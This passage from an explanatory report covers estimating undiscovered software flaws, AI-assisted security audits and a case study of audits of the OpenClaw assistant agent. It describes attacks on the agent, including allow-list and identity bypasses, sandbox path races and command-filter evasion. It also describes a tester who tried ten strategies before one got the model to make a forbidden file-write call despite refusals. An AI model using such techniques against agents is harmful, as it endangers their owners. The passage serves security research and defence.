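N is the estimated total number of flaws, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers each search found, and m is the number both found. Together, the two audits found 25 distinct flaws, so about five remain undiscovered.

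*Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) derives the same formula by estimating the number of flaws that neither inspector found. If the searches are independent, the odds that the second finds a flaw are the same whether or not the first found it. In the example, the second audit found 10 of the first audit's 20 flaws, so the odds are even. It also found five flaws that the first had missed, so at even odds there should be another five that both missed.

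The formula can be biased when the numbers are small, and it fails altogether when the searches have nothing in common, because m is then zero. A correction by the statistician Chapman reduces both problems:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

For the two audits, this gives 29.5 instead of 30.

Both formulas allow one search to be better than the other, but they assume that every flaw is equally easy to find, which isn't true of real flaws. Suppose a program has 100 easy flaws, which each search finds 80 percent of the time, and 100 hard ones, which each finds 10 percent of the time. Each search then finds 90 flaws, including 65 that both find, nearly all of them easy. Because the overlap is so large, the first formula estimates a total of 125 flaws, when there are really 200. The searches have found 115 distinct flaws, so the auditor would expect about 10 more, but 85 remain.

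Studies of software inspections disagree about whether two inspectors are enough to estimate the number of defects. El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated 1,000 inspections for each of 48 combinations of inspector skill and defect difficulty, with 30 defects in each program. Chapman's formula performed best overall. But *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* concludes that no model is accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the estimates are substantially too low.

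Part of the disagreement is about what the estimate is for. El-Emam and Laitenberger mainly asked whether it leads to the right decision about inspecting the code again. In one of their examples, inspectors have found 20 of 30 defects, and their organisation requires at least 57 percent. An estimate of 24 defects in total is 20 percent too low, but the code passes either way. The same error would matter if the inspectors had found only 16 defects. That is 53 percent of the actual total, so they should inspect the code again, but with an estimate of 24 the figure would be 67 percent and the code would pass.

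Because estimates are more often too low than too high, an auditor can trust an estimate that many flaws remain more than an estimate that few do. False findings inflate the counts, and merging different flaws because they share a symptom increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. Both searches must also have covered the same version of the code.

### Trying the formula on Anthropic's experiment

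In Anthropic's comparison of separate agents with a coordinated group, the separate agents found 21 flaws in the core directories and the group found about 133, roughly half of the 266 it found overall. Both methods found the same 12 flaws.

The plain formula gives 21 × 133 / 12, or about 233 flaws in the core directories. Chapman's version gives 22 × 134 / 13 − 1, or about 226. The two methods together found 21 + 133 − 12 = 142 distinct flaws there, which would leave 84 to 91 undiscovered.

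The 12 seem to belong to this pair, because Anthropic mentions them just after the figures for Claude Mythos Preview, the model used for both the 21 and the 266. Anthropic doesn't say whether all 12 were in the core directories, but they should have been if the separate agents kept to their assigned areas.

The estimate is still only an illustration. "Roughly half" could mean 45 or 55 percent of the group's flaws, so the plain formula could give a total anywhere from 210 to 256. Chance makes a bigger difference because the sample is so small. The group found 12 of the separate agents' 21 flaws, or 57 percent, and the 95 percent confidence interval for that share runs from about 34 to 78 percent. Dividing 133 by the ends of that interval gives totals of about 390 and 170.

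The search methods also differed, because the group could choose where to look. If it spent most of its time in parts of the core directories that the separate agents covered thinly, the overlap would be unusually small and the estimate too high. Anthropic doesn't explain how it decided that two findings matched.

Differences in how hard flaws are to find, and habits the two searches share, push the estimate down. Both methods used the same model, so neither could find a flaw that the model cannot recognise, and the overlap does not reflect such flaws. At best, the formula estimates how many flaws Mythos Preview could find by these methods, which may be far fewer than the code contains.

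### How often people find the same flaw

Two studies from 2017 measured how often different people discover the same flaw, and arrived at very different rates. Herr and colleagues examined records of serious flaws in four programs, including medium-severity ones for OpenSSL:

| Software | Years | Flaws | Reported by more than one party | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
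| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| Total | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

The other study, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), from the research organisation RAND, used data on a private stockpile of more than 200 zero-day exploits, which are attacks on flaws that have no public fix. After a year, outsiders had discovered about 5.7 percent of the flaws in such a stockpile. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* reports that the rate was below 1 percent in the first 90 days and reached 40 percent over the dataset's 14 years.

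The studies counted different events. Ablon and Bogart measured how often a flaw already known to one private group later became public. Herr and colleagues measured how often any two parties reported the same flaw to the software's developer. Popular programs with paid bounties attract many people to the same code, so each flaw is more likely to be reported twice.

The two studies also looked at different kinds of flaws. The private group had collected flaws it could use in attacks, and Ablon and Bogart considered them fairly representative of what a sophisticated government might hold. Such flaws are probably harder to find than most flaws that people report to developers. About 60 percent of the group's flaws affected closed-source software, whereas Herr and colleagues studied open-source programs. The RAND sample was also small, with usable dates for only about 127 flaws.

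Both methods miss some rediscoveries. People have little reason to report a flaw again once the developer has published a fix, so Herr and colleagues could count mostly duplicates that arrived before the fix. A project that fixes flaws within a week leaves little time for a second report. The Intercept (2017) reports an objection from Jason Healey of Columbia University that the RAND figure counts only flaws that became public. If a criminal group or another government had found the same flaw and kept it secret, the study would not have counted the rediscovery.

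The Chrome data also suggest that some flaws are much easier to find than others. If every flaw were equally likely to be reported again, only about 6 percent of those with one duplicate report would be expected to have a second, but about 20 percent did. This pattern makes capture–recapture estimates too low, though differences in how long flaws stayed unfixed could explain part of it. The bug bounty company Bugcrowd told Herr and colleagues that its most severe flaws had the lowest rediscovery rate, at 16.9 percent, compared with 28.1 percent for the next level down.

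Both studies predate audits by language models, so their rates may not apply when many searchers use the same few models. But they show that flaws normally have a single discoverer. About seven in eight of the flaws that Herr and colleagues counted had only one reporting party on record.

### Repeated runs and findings that only one search makes

AI audits also often turn up flaws that only one run finds, even when the same model repeats the same search. PentesterLab (2026) reports that Aikido, a security software vendor, ran ten models three times each on 32 recently disclosed vulnerabilities. Pooling the three runs substantially improved coverage for most of the models, because one run would find a flaw that another had missed. This is a vendor's result. PentesterLab gives no scores and warns that the extra coverage brings more findings to check.

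Three runs that each found 20 percent of the flaws would together find about 49 percent if their findings were independent, but only 20 percent if they all found the same flaws. At Cloudflare, one run caught about half of what several runs found together, which suggests that repeated runs differ a good deal in what they find.

This could be consistent with Anthropic's observation that copies of a model tend to act alike. Runs may start in different places, and therefore find different flaws, but give similar results when they assess the same line. If so, repeating a search is a good way to find more candidates but a poor way to confirm one. Neither Aikido's test nor Anthropic's experiment separates the effect of different starting points from that of similar assessments.

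Vendors' benchmarks show that a second model's failure to report a flaw is weak evidence that the flaw isn't real. In Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost*, nine of the 11 models and variants found less than a quarter of the vulnerabilities, but precision, the share of reported flaws that were real, was between 68 and 89 percent for all 11. DeepSeek V4 Flash found the fewest flaws, only one in 15, but had the highest precision. If all flaws were equally hard to find, a second model that finds 24 percent of them would miss about three-quarters of the first model's real findings.

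A model's measured thoroughness depends heavily on the test, so an auditor can't simply look it up. Claude Opus 4.8 had a recall of 14.3 percent in Semgrep's test. In Appen's *Security Benchmark*, which covers 141 human-verified vulnerabilities, it came first of 21 models with 62.4 percent.

Appen has two experts examine the code independently, and its list of known flaws includes some that only one of them caught. A third expert checks their findings, settles disagreements and looks for anything both missed. Vercel's *DeepsecBench* similarly allows for real flaws outside its list of 231 known findings. When a model reports a flaw that isn't on the list, a judge model decides whether it is real, and if so, the report can count in the first model's favour.

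An auditor who kept only the findings that two searches agreed on would discard many real flaws and tend to keep the ones that are easy to find. Agreement is more useful for deciding which findings to test first.

Likewise, if both firms found the mail agent's flaw by reading the code, someone still has to reproduce it with a real email. Once the flaw is reproduced, the finding is verified, even if only one firm noticed it.

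## OpenClaw, one agent system audited by many methods

OpenClaw is the assistant agent whose maintainers close reports that consist only of prompt injection. Security firms and academics have examined it repeatedly since January 2026, using most of the methods described so far, so it is useful for comparing those methods on one target. The comparison is loose because the code changed a great deal between audits.

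### What OpenClaw does and whom it trusts

OpenClaw was first called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, and SecurityWeek notes that all three names refer to the same product. Its developer, Peter Steinberger, announced on 14 February 2026 that he was joining OpenAI, and the project began moving to a foundation that OpenAI supports.

An owner installs OpenClaw on a computer and talks to it through chat apps. A central program, the *Gateway*, receives the messages, passes them to a model and runs the tools that the model calls. The tools can run commands, edit files, control a web browser and start further agent sessions. Outside text arrives in chat messages, uploaded files, web search results, webhooks, messages from other agents, and skills and plugins downloaded from ClawHub, a public registry. CertiK, a security company, counts more than 20 supported messaging platforms in its *OpenClaw Security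 Report*.

OpenClaw's *Security* page describes the default protections. On an ordinary installation, the Gateway accepts connections only from the same machine. Container images are a documented exception and accept outside connections by default. On most chat services, a stranger who sends a direct message gets a pairing code instead of an answer, and the owner has to approve group chats.

OpenClaw's trust model has one boundary per Gateway. Anyone who logs in as an operator or can edit the configuration is trusted, so OpenClaw would probably not act on a report that one operator can reach another's files on a shared Gateway. In May 2026 the model's wording described a personal assistant for a single user, and by July it also covered a team whose members trust each other. Auditors in February and September therefore had different rules to measure against.

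### Two searches of the February code

Most of the results below are *security advisories* on GitHub, a code-hosting site. A researcher files an advisory privately, and the maintainers either publish or close it.

AISLE, a company with an autonomous AI system for finding flaws, searched OpenClaw for about two weeks up to mid-February. Fort reports in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures* that the system found 15 of the 73 vulnerabilities public by then, one of them critical, nine high and five moderate. Most of these are failures to check properly whether a caller has permission to use the agent. In the critical one, the voice-call extension compared only the end of a caller's number with the approved list and also accepted an empty number, so an anonymous caller could reach the agent and its tools. The mail agent's policy engine has a similar flaw because it compares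 only the first characters of a path.

Fort, who co-founded AISLE, does not say which version of OpenClaw AISLE's system examined or how the company tested its findings before reporting them. The published advisories show that the maintainers accepted the 15 flaws, but not how many other candidates the system produced.

Endor Labs searched the code in the same weeks with an AI-based data-flow analyser and explained its checks in more detail. It found seven flaws, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Reveal Six New OpenClaw Vulnerabilities* lists the first six. Three let an attacker make the server send a request to an address the attacker chooses, two involve webhooks that didn't properly verify the sender, and one is a path flaw in browser uploads.

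Kennedy (2026), in *AI SAST Finding*, describes the seventh, another path flaw, in the tool that applies edits to files. The analyser followed the path from the incoming request through three layers of code to the lines that write and delete files. Agent Audit stops at function boundaries, so it could not have made that connection. The code kept the path inside a sandbox folder if the owner had configured one. Otherwise, which was the default outside Docker, it did not check the path.

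Kennedy then tried to trigger the flaw in a running copy, which required getting the model to make a tool call with the forbidden path. Nine of ten strategies failed. In five, the model returned text instead of a tool call, in three it refused, and in one it removed the dangerous part of the path. The tenth worked, and the harness wrote the file. A tester who stopped after nine might have concluded that the flaw was unreachable. Kennedy warns that repeated runs may give different results but doesn't report a success rate. When the sandbox folder was configured, the harness blocked the write even though the model had made the call.

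The attacker in this test needs a valid access token. OpenClaw's maintainers have since mocked reports that amount to "if I already have the token I can do bad things", but they fixed this one on 14 February and published an advisory five days later. They may have done so because permission to talk to an agent need not include permission to write anywhere on its disk, though the trust model could also be interpreted as granting both.

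### Cyera's four flaws in April

Cyera, a data security company, reported four flaws on 22 April, and the maintainers published advisories and fixes the next day. Cyera's *Four New OpenClaw Vulnerabilities* explains what caused the flaws but not how the researchers looked for them.

Two of the flaws, one affecting reading and the other writing, are time-of-check to time-of-use errors in OpenShell, a sandbox for OpenClaw. An attacker could substitute a link after the path check. In the third, the command filter did not correctly account for how the shell would expand part of an approved command, which could reveal passwords and keys. In the fourth, the Gateway accepted a caller's claim to be the owner. The fix gives owners and non-owners different tokens and uses the token to determine the caller's status.

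Cyera's *Claw Chain* (2026) presents the four flaws as successive steps of one attack, from a first foothold to lasting control. The attack starts with the attacker's code already running inside the sandbox. The attacker can then use three of the flaws immediately, but the fourth affects only owners who use an approved-command list. Cyera calls the combination realistic but doesn't report running the whole attack, so there is better evidence for the individual flaws than for the full chain.

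*OpenClaw Flaws* (2026), a second-hand account in The Hacker News, says the command-filter flaw lets an attacker run unapproved commands, while Cyera says it mainly exposes data. The Hacker News gives the fixed version as 2026.4.22, but Cyera's timeline has the fixes entering the code on 23 April. OpenClaw's version numbers look like dates, but a later release is numbered 2026.7.33, which can't be one, so looking for the fix in a copy's code is a more reliable way to tell whether it is safe than going by its version number.

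### Threat models and the built-in check

*OpenClaw Threat Model* (Huang, 2026), published by the Cloud Security Alliance, sorts threats into seven layers, from the model up to the plug-in registry. Most entries have a severity rating, a source file and a list of protections. A reviewer could use the document as a first draft of the lists of entry points and tools.

The protections Huang cites need testing before anyone relies on them. Huang rates forged sender identities as a medium threat and points to code that verifies senders on chat services that support it. Days earlier, AISLE had published a high-severity flaw that let a sender get past an approved list by changing their display name. Huang also says that sub-agents start with restricted tools by default, but CertiK found published flaws in which sandbox restrictions were not applied to child sessions. For two sandbox threats, the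 file Huang cites as the protection appears from its name to be a test, which can describe correct behaviour but not enforce it.

Arithmetic is enough to judge a few of the threats, such as a stranger guessing a pairing code. Each code has eight characters from an alphabet of 29, which gives about 500 billion possibilities. Codes expire after an hour, and each chat service can have at most three requests pending. A stranger who could try 1,000 codes a second for the full hour would have roughly a 1 in 46,000 chance of guessing one of the three pending codes.

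CertiK instead reviewed advisories and other data available before 18 March, covering more than 280 advisories, including over 60 ways to bypass approved-sender lists. Its most useful finding is that path flaws kept appearing in separate parts of OpenClaw because each part had its own path check instead of using a shared one. An auditor looking at a single flaw would have had trouble seeing this. MITRE (2026) also investigated OpenClaw in February and reported seven attack techniques that it considers unique to the system, along with mitigations.

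OpenClaw includes a configuration audit that an owner can run with one command. According to Huang, it warns about problems such as private files that other users of the machine can read, a Gateway open to the network without a password, and direct messages open to anyone. A deeper version also contacts the running Gateway. Huang points out that someone could mistake a failed connection for a clean result, although the output records the failure.

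This command checks one installation's settings, so it would probably have missed Endor Labs' seventh flaw, which was present under the default settings. But it can catch mistakes that a search of the code would never reveal. CertiK considers careless deployment at least as risky as bugs and cites more than 135,000 installations exposed to the internet. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions and GitHub issues, notes that controlled evaluations often leave out misconfiguration and other deployment failures.

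### The Trail of Bits engagement

Trail of Bits, a security consultancy, did the latest of these audits as part of OpenAI's Patch the Planet initiative. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), dated 21 September, is an AI-generated summary of a recap on OpenClaw's own site. It reports 24 confirmed vulnerabilities across 27 private advisories. None was critical, two were high severity, 16 were medium and six were low. The fixes are in version 2026.8.1 and the long-term support release 2026.7.33.

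The search used OpenAI's Codex, and Trail of Bits' experts reviewed what it found. ClawBeat gives no further detail, but OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes the techniques the initiative used on other projects. In one, software starts from a list of old CVEs and works through these steps:

1. It extracts the pattern behind each old flaw.
2. A separate Codex run looks for the same pattern in the code under audit.
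3. Two AI judges check each candidate for signs of a false alarm.
4. Another check removes duplicates.
5. A last check decides which candidates have enough evidence to go to an engineer.
6. The engineer confirms or rejects them by hand.

OpenClaw would suit this technique well because it has hundreds of published advisories to learn from. If Trail of Bits did use the technique on OpenClaw, the audit would naturally find flaws similar to earlier ones.

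ClawBeat lists four recurring problems, and the checks on the mail agent's policy engine already cover three of them. The first is that permissions get lost during a request with several steps, for example when the mail agent's morning job hands its summary to a sub-agent that has the permissions of the owner's chat.

The next problem is that a single entity can have several internal names. Suppose the mail agent's rules refer to the calendar agent as "calendar", while the harness also identifies it by a session number and an account address. If the owner blocks "calendar" and a request arrives under the account address, the block doesn't match. A reviewer can list every name the code uses for each person, agent and tool, find where it converts one name into another, and send the same forbidden request under each name. Under OpenClaw's trust model, a session's identifier only directs messages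 and grants no rights, so the reviewer would also look for code that treats the identifier as proof of who is asking.

Trail of Bits also found code that checked one thing and then used another, as with the path at line 15 of the mail agent's policy engine and the links in Cyera's OpenShell flaws. The remaining problem was that tasks already running kept their access after it was revoked. Khan tested cancelled tool calls and found a related failure in six agent frameworks, so OpenClaw is probably not unusual.

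Two stages of human checking and the released fixes are good reasons to believe that the 24 defects were real. But ClawBeat doesn't say how many candidates the AI search produced, so readers can't calculate the search's precision from this account. It also mentions no planted flaws that could be used to estimate recall. It doesn't explain the gap between 24 vulnerabilities and 27 advisories, which could come from duplicates or from reports that failed review. OpenAI supports OpenClaw, supplied the models and runs the initiative, so a fuller report from Trail of Bits would be stronger evidence than the project's recap.

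### Matching the findings

| Audit | Date in 2026 | Version examined | Method | Who checked the findings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISLE | First half of February | Not stated | Autonomous AI analyser | Maintainers, by publishing advisories | 15 flaws: 1 critical, 9 high, 5 moderate |
| Endor Labs | February | Up to 2026.2.13 for the seventh flaw | AI data-flow analysis, then exploits built by hand | Kennedy, then the maintainers | 7 flaws, scored from 6.5 to 8.8 where a score exists |
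| Huang, for the Cloud Security Alliance | 20 February | Not stated | Threat model tied to source files | No tests reported | Threats and protections in seven layers |
| CertiK | Data to 18 March | Many | Review of architecture and published advisories | Relies on the advisories | Common causes across 280+ advisories |
| Cyera | 22–23 April | Before the April fixes | Not stated | Maintainers | 4 flaws: 1 critical, 3 high |
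| Built-in audit | Whenever the owner runs it | The installed one | Checks settings and file permissions | The owner | Warnings about one installation |
| Trail of Bits | Reported 21 September | Not stated | AI-assisted search, then expert review | Trail of Bits, then the maintainers | 24 flaws: 2 high, 16 medium, 6 low |

The two February searches are the closest to a pair of blind investigations. Fort gives advisory numbers and descriptions for AISLE's ten most serious flaws, and none appears to match any of Endor Labs' seven. With no overlap, the plain capture–recapture formula can't give an estimate, because it would divide by zero. Fort gives no advisory numbers for AISLE's five moderate flaws. One of these, a login bypass in a webhook, could be the same as a moderate webhook flaw that Endor Labs found, but the description is too short to tell.

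Cyera's four advisories match none of the numbered ones from February. Trail of Bits' 24 can't be matched individually because ClawBeat gives neither numbers nor descriptions, so they can only be compared by type:

| Type of defect | AISLE and Endor Labs, February | Cyera, April | Trail of Bits, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy engine and the shell interpret a command differently | 2 flaws | 1 flaw | Not mentioned |
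| A path check is missing, or separate from the use of the file | 2 flaws | 2 flaws | Checks that don't match what is used |
| The harness accepts a false identity or rank | Several flaws | 1 flaw | Possibly, through multiple names |
| Permissions get lost between steps | None listed | None | Yes |
| Revoked access stays in force | None listed | None | Yes |

The first three rows show a pattern similar to the one Novee found in Claude Code Action, where each fix closed one hole and left related ones open. Command filtering is the clearest case. In February, AISLE found two ways for the shell to interpret a command differently from the filter. CertiK's review describes another, in which a shortened option got past the filter, and Cyera found one more in April. Fixing one of these flaws wouldn't have stopped the others, but they all come from the assumption that the engine can predict what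 the shell will do.

The last two rows may show that Trail of Bits looked more carefully at requests with several steps. But by March CertiK had already seen restrictions fail to reach child sessions, so at least one of these types was known before Trail of Bits started. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) sorts 470 advisories by the part of the system they affect and the attack technique. Sorting Trail of Bits' findings the same way, once their advisories are public, would allow a finer comparison.

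### Why the counts cannot rank the methods

The counts in the results column are not a reliable way to rank the audits. By count, a late January audit would come first, ahead of Trail of Bits, AISLE, Endor Labs and Cyera, in that order. Kaspersky's *Don’t get pinched* reports that the audit identified 512 vulnerabilities, about seven times as many as the 73 that had public advisories two weeks later. But a raw scan can easily produce a number that large. In HolmesGPT, one produced 2,143 findings before anyone sorted them.

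The audits also examined different versions of the code. In February, OpenClaw was a few months old and few people had reviewed it, so the easy flaws were still there to find. By the end of April, the project had published 535 advisories. Trail of Bits found 24 more flaws, which may have been harder than finding 15 in February. But the project also kept adding features, and new code brings new flaws.

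Scope also affects what a team finds, because a team that searches only one part of the system cannot find flaws in the others, however good its method. Several of AISLE's most serious findings are in extensions for particular chat services, while Cyera's are in the sandbox, the command filter and the Gateway. None of the accounts gives figures for tokens or working hours that would allow a comparison of effort.

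Severity labels are not comparable either. Two-thirds of the flaws AISLE found were rated high or critical, compared with one in 12 of those Trail of Bits found. Earlier fixes could explain the difference, but so could stricter scoring. The Hacker News lists two scores for each of the path flaws Cyera found: 9.6 and 6.3 for the write flaw, and 7.7 and 6.3 for the read flaw. Of Cyera's four findings, one is critical and three are high if the higher scores are used, while two are high and two are medium if the lower scores are used.

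The totals vary with the source and the counting rules. *ASTELD* (2026) cites trackers with more than 100 advisories and more than ten CVEs in the five months after OpenClaw became popular, and notes that other summaries reached larger totals under different rules. CertiK counts more than 280 advisories and 100 CVEs by March. The credits in Fort's table of contributors add up to 75 for 73 advisories because some advisories credit more than one researcher. AISLE's own total of 15 combines the credits of three people.

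A fair ranking would need one frozen version, equal time and budgets, and judges who don't know which method produced which report. Lv and colleagues' test of AGENTLENS on 20 known OpenClaw flaws at least used a set version and a set list of flaws, but it didn't include any of the audits in the table.

### What bad reports cost the maintainers

OpenClaw's maintainers have to read all of these reports, and they counted 1,309 advisories filed between 10 January and 30 April, or about 12 a day. They published 535, closed 746 as invalid and had not decided on the other 28. They therefore accepted 42 percent of the reports they decided on. In January the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bug bounty because of similar reports, which sounded technical but described nothing an attacker could exploit.

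Reports marked critical, the highest severity, were the least reliable. OpenClaw's maintainers closed 95 of these 109 reports (87 percent) as invalid, compared with 54 percent of the rest. Relabeling may explain part of the difference. A genuine report leaves the critical group if the maintainers lower it to high before publishing it, while an invalid report probably keeps its original label because nobody bothers to correct it.

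"Invalid" also means invalid under OpenClaw's trust model. The maintainers wrote down that model partly to cite it when closing reports, and many of the rejections are justified, such as those of reports that object only to the agent running commands, which it was built to do. But the same people write the rules, judge the reports and benefit when few flaws are accepted. An outside reviewer could test the process by rechecking a random sample of the 746 reports, but OpenClaw reports no such check.

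Patch the Planet moves this work to the people who search for flaws. Before a maintainer sees anything, Trail of Bits' engineers reproduce the evidence, compare the finding with the project's documentation and threat model, remove duplicates and reassess the severity. They also write patches. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* argues that finding bugs is now the easy part. It considers removing duplicates the easiest sorting task to automate. Identifying false alarms and judging severity are harder, because models rate everything as critical without guidance. Written security documentation from the project helped a great deal, which supports OpenClaw's decision to publish its trust model.

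Good reports can lead to quick fixes. The maintainers of aiohttp, a networking library, took only hours to fix all eight problems that Trail of Bits reported to them privately. In a comment on Trail of Bits' site, one maintainer says that other AI-generated reports are usually right about the bug but nearly always wrong about the project's security model. Trail of Bits chose which comments to display, but OpenClaw's maintainers make much the same complaint.

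Checking reports before submission reduces the number of false reports, but not the number of real flaws that need fixing. Trail of Bits has tallied 2,055 reported issues across 72 codebases so far. Engineers have written patches for 679 of them, and projects have accepted 472 of those patches. The other 1,376 issues, about two-thirds, are confirmed but have no patch yet.
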